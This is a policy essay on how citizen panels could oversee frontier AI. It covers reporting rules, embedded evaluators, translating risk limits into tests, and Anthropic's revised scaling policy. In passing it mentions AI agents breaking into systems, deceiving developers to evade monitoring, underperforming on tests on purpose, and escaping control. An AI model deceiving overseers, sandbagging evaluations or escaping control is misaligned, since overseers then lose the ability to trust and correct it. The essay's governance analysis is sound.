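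OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models they host, have both warned American policymakers about powerful models with public weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies would benefit from rules that hinder their open rivals. Researchers and start-ups reply that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress, and many start-ups depend on free models. Citizens chosen by lot would usually have no stake in either kind of business.

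A national panel could do little about weights published abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak safeguards for irreversible release. It notes that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the most advanced models, that Chinese developers are publishing more weights, and that such models are hard to control once released. If a British panel refused Osprey's developer permission to publish the model's weights, British users could still download a Chinese model of similar ability.

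Thieves could also publish a model's weights. If they stole Osprey's during internal testing in August, a November hearing on whether to publish them would be pointless. Any limit on publishing weights therefore depends on security that is in place by the time training starts.

When a company wants to restart a model after an incident, the panel has unusually good evidence, because investigators can describe the fault and test the repair. But if the incident happened inside the company, outsiders may not know the model was stopped. OpenAI has said it temporarily slowed model development after the Hugging Face break-in, but no American law required it to get anyone's approval before resuming its normal pace.

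Companies also publish little about how they would contain a model that escaped. Guidelight AI Standards graded the published plans of five of them, according to the design company ZURB. OpenAI scored highest, with only 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Legal risk may be one reason companies publish so little. A lawyer told the news site TechCrunch that a company could face a claim of deceptive marketing if it broke a very specific promise. A panel could remove that excuse by setting the conditions for a restart itself. For example, it could require the company to identify the cause and an outside evaluator to repeat the test that went wrong.

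### What the law reveals about internal use

A panel cannot act on internal use that it doesn't know about. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. If Osprey's developer started using it the day after sending a summary, the state might not learn of it for nearly three months. The state also receives only a summary, not the underlying evidence. SB 53 exempts the summary from public-records requests, so a citizen panel would need a new legal right to read it.

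SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. It covers loss of control if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks into another company without hurting anyone, the main remaining ground for reporting is that it deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. A developer could dispute whether a break-in during a hacking test met those conditions. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

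Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law. An annual audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules for internal use, but often months after a newer model had replaced the one involved.

The European Union can learn about a model earlier. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk or the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission might hear about Osprey during training. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice are also subject to its rule on outside evaluators.

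But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Its preamble, though, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. A lawyer could therefore argue either way on whether the Act covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses heavily and does not plan to sell.

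### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface before release. They could see how Osprey answered questions, but not what permissions the developer's staff had given it or whether anyone was checking its work. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and drug manufacturing.

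After Amodei and Altman promised such access in September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators have full control over what they write. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or money, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

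On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

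METR's reviews in the autumn show how much the terms of access and publication matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but could publish less of it. The evaluators freely stated their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR described what was missing, so readers at least know that the conclusions depend on evidence they cannot check.

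A panel would have the same difficulty unless its members could see the evidence in private, as jurors sometimes see trade secrets in a closed courtroom. That would be easier with one standing group than with forty new people for each case, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Seeing the evidence would therefore help members understand why the experts were uncertain, but would not resolve that uncertainty.

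Evaluators also need enough time. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The records were so extensive that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also recommend that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the company's board and, if neither works, to a government body.

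A law could add the citizen panel to that list. An evaluator inside the company when staff began using Osprey could alert the panel that week, whereas California might wait three months for a summary. The evaluator could also tell the panel if the company was using the model for work it had not mentioned, such as training Osprey's successor.

This all currently depends on the companies' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that invite evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. The White House has tried to widen participation with a voluntary accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December, the six agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. But there is no deadline for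 the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Powers and protection for insiders

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the AI Security Institute access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act if the institute judges a model more dangerous than the company does. The committee therefore wants powers that don't depend on companies' consent, including tighter controls on training and internal use and a power to halt deployment. Parliament had not acted on these recommendations by early December. Even if it does, a British power would be very hard to apply to a model used only in a San Francisco office.

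Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to companies for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether the minister thought them adequate. Her letter was published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Employees can reveal what official reports leave out. The public learned of the debate over unreleased models because more than two dozen people talked to Axios. The former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who gave evidence to MPs had left over safety concerns, according to the UK Parliament. Former employees can describe a company only as it was before they left, possibly several models ago, so a panel would also need to hear from current staff.

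SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An engineer who trained Osprey and noticed it hiding part of its work might not qualify, and a contractor would not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as the last of the ten gaps it identifies.

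A law could let any worker at a frontier company, including a contractor, report directly to the panel's staff. The staff would have to check each report before the panel acted on it, because the worker may be mistaken or see only part of a large project. If evaluators were already working inside the company, they could often do this within days.

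## Who turns citizens' risk limits into technical tests

A company's evaluators can tell a panel whether a model is within the panel's risk limit only if somebody has turned that limit into tests. Forty citizens might agree that no company should make a mass killing noticeably more likely, but an engineer testing Osprey needs to know which tasks to set, how many people should attempt them and what score is too high. Whoever decides these things does a large part of the panel's job, perhaps without anybody noticing.

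### From a value to a verdict

The table follows one limit through seven steps, with invented details for Osprey.

| Step | Osprey example | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | no company should make a mass killing noticeably more likely | how far benefits can excuse a risk |
| Numerical risk limit | Osprey may add at most one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | which harms count, and over what period |
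| Risk model | the stages from wanting to attack to killing people, with a probability for each | which attackers and methods to include |
| Capability threshold | Osprey triples an attacker's chance of success | how to get from a probability to an ability |
| Evaluation | novices try harmless versions of the laboratory work, with and without Osprey | how many novices, and what counts as success |
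| Safeguard requirement | filters and identity checks must stop 95% of attempts to misuse Osprey | who plays the attacker, and how hard they try |
| Verdict | release, add safeguards or wait | what to do if the results are unclear |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies use a risk limit to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, and that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base any decision on the limit alone.

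This advice is awkward for a citizen panel, because its limit is supposed to be binding. If officials may set the limit aside whenever they distrust an estimate, they decide when the limit applies. Without that discretion, though, a poor estimate can block a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

The panel could not copy its number from another industry, because limits differ widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at one in a billion.

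Somebody also has to decide which harms the number covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. If Osprey's panel meant one in 100,000 to cover every kind of mass harm, but officials applied it separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they would allow three times as much risk as the panel did.

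### How American regulators did it for reactors

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, expert advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged it to adopt numerical safety goals. Engineers and appointed officials chose the criteria, although Hossein Nourbakhsh calls this a "predominantly social and political task" in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

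The final policy, from 1986, starts with values. People should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The Commission then turned these values into two health objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other kind of accident.
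- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about one in 500 died of cancer. The limits therefore came to roughly one in 2 million and one in 500,000 a year.

Nobody can measure such small risks around a working plant, so engineers calculate core damage frequency, which is how often they expect a reactor to overheat badly enough to ruin its fuel. The NRC's accident studies suggest that after such an accident, even if the containment building failed, a person living within ten miles would have about a four in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If core damage happens less than once in 10,000 years, that person's risk is below about one in 2.5 million a year, a fifth of the limit. A plant with a core damage frequency below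 one in 10,000 a year therefore more or less meets the cancer objective.

The experts kept changing the chain while they built it. A trial version in 1983 averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. The final version used ten miles, which is stricter because it leaves out distant people who would receive little radiation. The Commission also dropped the trial version's limit on core melts. In 1987 its advisers proposed restoring that limit as part of the lowest of four levels of criteria.

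Those four levels were not quite consistent. The advisers wanted a core melt less than once in 10,000 years, and at most a one in ten chance that a melt would cause a large release of radiation. Together these would allow a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the level above permitted, though the advisers called the one in ten figure a minimum requirement.

Officials argued for years about whether preventing core damage should be a fundamental safety goal. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998) discusses a proposal to make it one, and *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) reports that the Commission declined. The decision mattered to people living near reactors, many of whom would consider a core melt a disaster even if the building contained it and nobody died.

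The health objectives also leave out harms other than death. In 1980 the advisers discussed the loss of farmland or a water supply but proposed no limit on either. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, although radiation killed very few. A lay panel might well have asked about losing homes and land before it asked about cancer.

The NRC had a much easier job than anyone translating a limit for Osprey, because it had used a method for estimating the risk of reactor accidents since 1975 and American reactors were broadly similar. Even so, the NRC uses its safety goals to judge general rules, not to license particular plants. Core damage is also hard to define for new reactor designs whose fuel is already liquid. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes an NRC staff proposal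 for a broader measure that would suit any technology. Capability thresholds for today's AI models could become outdated in the same way, even if citizens' views of acceptable risk did not change.

### Estimating the risk a model adds

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to build a similar method for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first choose specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a certain kind of company. They then estimate, for attacks made without AI, the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from each success.

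Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model lets each group make six attempts and doubles the chance of success, the expected damage triples to $60 million, although neither change alone would triple it.

Murray and colleagues connect these figures to test results by asking experts to imagine a model that can solve a given test problem but nothing harder. The experts estimate how much such a model would help the attackers, discuss their answers and revise them. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the danger in question.

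Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. Its answers closely matched those of only one of the two groups of human experts. The method would make estimates much cheaper, but suspicious citizens might object to an AI model judging how dangerous AI models are.

The method does not produce a total risk to compare with the panel's limit, because credible estimates need narrow scenarios and nobody can cover them all. It also favours kinds of attack that have happened before, and probably underestimates rare disasters. Murray and colleagues have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. If a model does worse on a test than it could, because evaluators didn't try hard enough or because it held back, every estimate based on that test will be too low.

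These weaknesses matter most for the panel's main concern, engineered pandemics. A company that suffers hundreds of cyberattacks can compare a forecast with what happens next, but nobody would want to test pandemic forecasts that way.

### How a baseline changes the rule

Suppose Osprey's panel limits the added yearly chance of mass harm, L, to one in 100,000. Experts estimate the baseline, b, which is the yearly chance of mass harm without Osprey, at one in 10,000. Osprey multiplies attackers' chance of success by u, and its safeguards stop a share m of attempts to misuse it. Attackers whom the safeguards stop are no better off than before. If every attacker tries to use Osprey, the risk it adds is b × (u − 1) × (1 − m). To stay within the limit,

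(u − 1) × (1 − m) ≤ L / b = 0.1.

If Osprey triples the chance of success, u is 3, so m must be at least 0.95. The developer may release Osprey if its safeguards stop at least 19 out of 20 attempts.

If another group of equally competent experts puts the baseline at one in 1,000, the right-hand side of the formula falls to 0.01 and m must be at least 0.995. The safeguards may then let through only one attempt in 200, instead of one in 20. The experts' different estimate makes the developer's rule ten times stricter, even though the citizens' limit is the same.

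The table shows the share of attempts that the safeguards must stop for other values.

| Osprey multiplies success by | Baseline 1 in 100,000 | Baseline 1 in 10,000 | Baseline 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 11 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Fifty years without an attack would not be enough to tell which baseline is right. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 99.5% if the yearly chance of an attack were one in 10,000, and still 95% if it were one in 1,000.

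The baseline also affects what evaluators have to measure. If the developer can only build safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, the capability threshold is the point at which Osprey triples the success rate under the lower estimate, or raises it by a fifth under the higher one. If 10% of novices can do the laboratory work without help, then by a standard calculation evaluators would need about 60 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 3,800 to detect a rise to 12%. The stricter threshold might be impossible to test in practice, so evaluators would have to rely on indirect evidence.

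Evaluators also have to choose whether to count rival models in the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers measure added risk against different baselines. If Heron, already on sale without effective safeguards, helps attackers as much as Osprey does, Osprey's developer can say that its model adds no risk and needs no safeguards. Heron's developer can then say the same about Heron. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

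The formula also assumes that Osprey does not encourage more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts as well as tripling the chance of success, the risk without safeguards would be six times the baseline. The safeguards would then have to stop 98% of misuse, even with the original baseline.

### Candidates for the job

Five kinds of organisation could do the translation.

| Translator | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
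|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | knows its own model best, but less about attackers | poor, because it loses money if the model waits | to its owners, and to the state where the law requires |
| Government institute | can test models and see secret intelligence | independent of companies, but not of ministers | to ministers, and through them to voters |
| Licensed verifier | skilled at testing, but qualified people are scarce | depends on who chooses and pays it | can lose its licence |
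| Standards body | draws on many countries and industries | often relies on company staff to write drafts | weak, since voters cannot remove its members |
| Mixed panel of specialists, officials and citizens | broad, if its staff are good | good, if no group dominates | has to give reasons, but members serve briefly |

Developers do most of this work now, and they can leave out the number that defines the limit. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's threshold for weapons was a model that gives a non-expert "material uplift", but the company did not define how much help was material. In the example above, "material" could mean a rise of a fifth or a tripling. A developer that knows which estimate would let it release Osprey also has a reason to prefer that estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages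 of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total toward the result they want.

A government institute could combine knowledge that companies and governments usually hold separately. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about who is trying to obtain weapons and where the country is vulnerable. However, an institute answers to ministers, who may want the investment that a new model brings. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff to turn citizens' limits into tests, but it does not seek to impose binding requirements on developers.

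Licensed verifiers have become popular with American legislators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such an organisation as a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specific criteria. States differ on who writes those criteria. Connecticut is running a pilot in which up to five verifiers will assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A bill in Ohio would license verifiers to assess whichever risks they chose.

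SB 813, one of California's two new auditing laws, lets verifiers do some of the work of turning risk limits into technical tests. Would-be verifiers must propose the metrics and methods they will use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028 a state agency must set the criteria for approving them, with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but the law reserves no place for ordinary citizens. The scheme is voluntary, according to Senator McNerney's office, so developers need not hire a verifier.

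A company that does hire a verifier may pay it directly at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents obvious bribery, but a verifier that fails Osprey may still lose the company as a customer, a risk commercial ethics boards also face. Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a fund and an administrator select the verifiers.

Separate funding would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few of them, and that many share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. A verifier could be honest about Osprey and still overlook a danger because nobody in that circle takes it seriously. Kalkar and colleagues also think verifiers should not decide which risks call for regulation, which would leave a clear role for a citizen panel. However, several members of their team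 work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in how the field develops.

Standards bodies are good at getting many organisations to measure the same thing in the same way. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and cover narrower systems. Experts also disagree about much of the science, and committees that work by consensus tend to adopt only what is already uncontroversial.

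A mixed panel resembles the stakeholder panels that surveyed experts preferred, but its citizens could defer to the scientists, as lay members of research ethics boards often did. Three citizens on a panel with ten virologists would probably accept the virologists' baseline, and their presence could make it look as though the public had approved it.

A government institute therefore seems best placed to lead the work of turning the panel's limits into tests, with licensed verifiers running the tests and developers supplying data. None of these groups has a better claim than the panel to make the remaining value judgements.

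### Values inside the measurements

In philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk holds that researchers cannot avoid such judgements. Inductive risk is the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence. Richard Rudner made the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

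Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Osprey's evaluators might report a 30% chance that it triples attackers' success, and the panel could say in advance whether 30% is too high. Translators should divide the work this way as far as they can.

But researchers have to make choices before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas describes pathologists who examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and had to say which growths were cancerous. Some growths were borderline, and different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. A 1990 review paid for by the paper industry counted fewer than the original study. A pathologist who worried more about missing a poison than about restricting a harmless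 chemical would have had a reason to count the borderline growths as cancerous.

Evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. A novice working with Osprey might complete nine of ten steps and then contaminate the sample. If the evaluators count that as a failure, Osprey looks safer, but a real attacker could try again the next day.

The safeguards required also depend on how experts' estimates are combined. Suppose five experts estimate the baseline at one in 100,000, one in 30,000, one in 10,000, one in 3,000 and one in 1,000. The median is one in 10,000, so a model that triples success needs safeguards that stop 95% of misuse. The mean is about one in 3,400, because the highest estimate pulls it up, and the safeguards must then stop 98.3%. The NRC chose mean estimates for its safety goals. There are good arguments for that, but using the median is also mathematically valid.

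Citizens' views matter on a technical question when competent people could reasonably choose either way and the choice affects who bears the risk. Whether a sample was contaminated, for example, is a matter of fact on which forty citizens have no special insight, so it doesn't need a vote.

### Taking the numbers back to the panel

The most direct remedy is to show the translation to the panel before anyone uses it. Translators might spend two months on Osprey's limit and then meet the members again for a weekend. Without needing to check the formula, the members could look at a table like the one above, hear two experts explain why their baselines differ by a factor of ten, and choose which baseline to use while the disagreement lasts. They might pick the higher one out of caution, or decide that their original limit was stricter than they intended.

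This meeting should take place before anyone has tested Osprey. Afterwards, everybody would know which baseline would allow Osprey to pass, so by choosing a baseline the panel would in effect be deciding whether to approve it.

The members could also check how the rule would have treated older models. The NRC did something similar during a two-year trial of its 1983 goals. Its staff compared the goals with some past decisions and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they handled uncertainty. If a translated limit would have blocked a model that has been on sale for a year without apparent harm, or passed one that caused a serious incident, the panel would have reason to question the limit or the translation. However, a year without apparent harm is weak evidence about a one in 100,000 risk, so the members should not loosen a limit for that reason alone.

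Publishing the assumptions lets people outside the panel find mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to record their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins, and to explain any later changes. For Osprey, the record could list each disputed number, who chose it and how far it would have to change to reverse the verdict. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

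Some of the record would have to stay secret, because estimates for each stage of a biological attack would help an attacker by revealing the stage at which most people fail. The public could see the overall baseline and the range of expert opinion, while a few panel members with security clearance checked the details.

The third remedy is a safety margin. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, explains that engineers derived the simpler nuclear measures to leave some room below the higher-level goals. If Osprey's translators aimed for one in a million instead of one in 100,000, they could underestimate the baseline tenfold without breaking the panel's limit. But even if the original baseline was right, a model that triples the chance of success would need safeguards that stop 99.5% of misuse, so the public would wait longer for some useful models.

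Safety margins also multiply. If four teams in turn each doubled the figure they passed on as a precaution, the final rule would be 16 times stricter than the panel's limit, even though no team had acted unreasonably. Each team should instead pass on its best estimate and its uncertainty. The panel can then add one margin at the end, and a later panel can change it.

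## Do limits set in advance anticipate the danger and bind when reached?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it thought the model was too dangerous. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. A citizen panel that set limits in advance would hope for this kind of result, but Anthropic's own written limits did not produce it.

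### A danger missing from the list

In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's set of if-then commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the edition then in force, lists four capability thresholds, none of which concerns hacking. They cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for a trusted model to sabotage important work, and the automation of research.

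Anthropic ran several hacking tests on Mythos Preview but was not required to act on any score. On the dangers its policy did cover, it judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low. Its decision to restrict the model was therefore a judgment about one model, closer to case-by-case approval than to a rule set in advance.

The footnote started an argument on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* took it as a sign that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic had limited a specific danger of a kind the policy doesn't address. If the commenter is right, Anthropic broke no promise, but a citizen panel with the same list of dangers would still have had no say in the release.

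The danger of hacking was foreseeable. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment mentions cyberattacks in its opening lines, and OpenAI has tracked hacking ability in its framework since 2023. OpenAI had also defined in advance the "critical" level of hacking ability that it could not rule out for Astra. A panel that had heard witnesses from both companies would probably have put hacking on its list.

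The panel could also have avoided the gap by limiting the total chance of mass harm from any cause, which would cover hacking without naming it, but evaluators would still have to think of testing for each danger. There would also have been time for a hearing on Mythos Preview, because the public announcement came six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. That internal use followed a 24-hour safety review, the first the company had held.

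### Tenfold growth between yearly reviews

Some dangers will surprise everybody, and a panel that meets once a year could be slow to respond. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best public models reach about 27 hours. Over a given number of months, the length grows by a factor of

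2^(months / 3.6).

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length | A 27-hour model's successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

A panel that wrote its criteria for models that can do 27 hours of a person's work could, a year later, be applying them to models that can do nearly seven working weeks of it. This trend may not last, and METR's tasks are mostly software, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. They are more relevant to dangers that depend on a model working alone for a long time, such as hacking or escaping control.

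An early-warning margin, like the buffer some companies leave before a tripwire, would have to allow for this growth. Suppose the panel fears models that can do a month's work (160 hours) unattended, and companies need six months to build the safeguards. The length of task models can do roughly triples in that time, so the warning has to come at about 50 hours. If the safeguards take a year, it has to come at 16 hours, which public models have already passed.

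Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between its models and a dangerous ability. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. The 2024 revision replaced the figure with informal estimates. It also ended advance board approval of tests, since the best tests changed too often. A citizen panel would have the same trouble approving tests, so it should approve the list of dangers and the size of the margin and leave the choice of tests to evaluators.

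Tests may also fail to show whether a model is inside the margin. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had responded to this uncertainty by adopting the stricter safeguards. A panel could make that response compulsory by requiring safeguards whenever a company cannot show that its model is below the threshold.

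An expiry date would force the panel to review its criteria. How companies respond would depend on what happens if the panel is late, as the HFEA was in reviewing its list. If an expired limit leaves companies free to release models, they gain by delaying its replacement. If it stops new releases, they have a reason to help the panel finish, although the panel may then rush to renew the old limit. The panel could also set the test scores and the list of dangers to expire every few months, and its limit on total risk only every few years.

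The law could also require a developer to refer a model to the panel if anyone testing or using it found a way for it to cause mass harm that the criteria didn't address. Only vetted partners could use the model until the panel decided.

Anthropic would presumably have referred Mythos Preview, since it had already decided to hold the model back. A less careful developer might claim to have noticed nothing, so the duty to refer also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. That trigger could be a jump in general ability well above the recent trend, like the one Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. If the panel set the trigger too low, it would soon be reviewing every model.

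### Promises that Anthropic revised

A limit that names the right danger is of little use if the company can change it once it is reached. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The table lists the main changes since then, drawn from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 and the company's explanations.

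| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one | dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its third-level security must stop | weapon-makers would more likely trick a model than steal it |
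| February 2026 | replaced the general promise to pause with conditional ones | if careful companies stop alone, careless ones set the pace |
| April 2026 | defined its threshold for automated research more exactly | the old wording had more than one possible meaning |
| May 2026 | rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | the old wording did not match the danger |
| July 2026 | reworded the research threshold again | it had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

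Some changes added oversight. Another revision in April 2026 let the trust that helps oversee the company ask for outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The most important change was the February rewrite, in which Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. The second is when it has strong evidence that all rivals that have or will soon have such a model are taking strong precautions, and its own precautions are weaker. It described its other safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It attributed the change to competition, ambiguous test results, slow governments and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. On safeguards, it cited a RAND report which found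 that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought all AI companies' safety promises were worthless. In the LessWrong discussion of the new policy, one commenter recalled that Anthropic's staff had never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did.

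Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered such critics in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so the model probably didn't cause it. But outsiders could not check this, and they had no vote on the change. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

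The change in May is a clearer example of a limit moving as a model reached it. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team to make new weapons of mass destruction. In April Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models. Seven weeks later it replaced the wording with a threshold that applies when a model can take the place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a limit does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it when a model reaches it.

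Anthropic has also been stricter than its policy required. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its automated-research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. Under the July policy, meeting that threshold called for more security research, fuller records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and outside review, but not a general halt.

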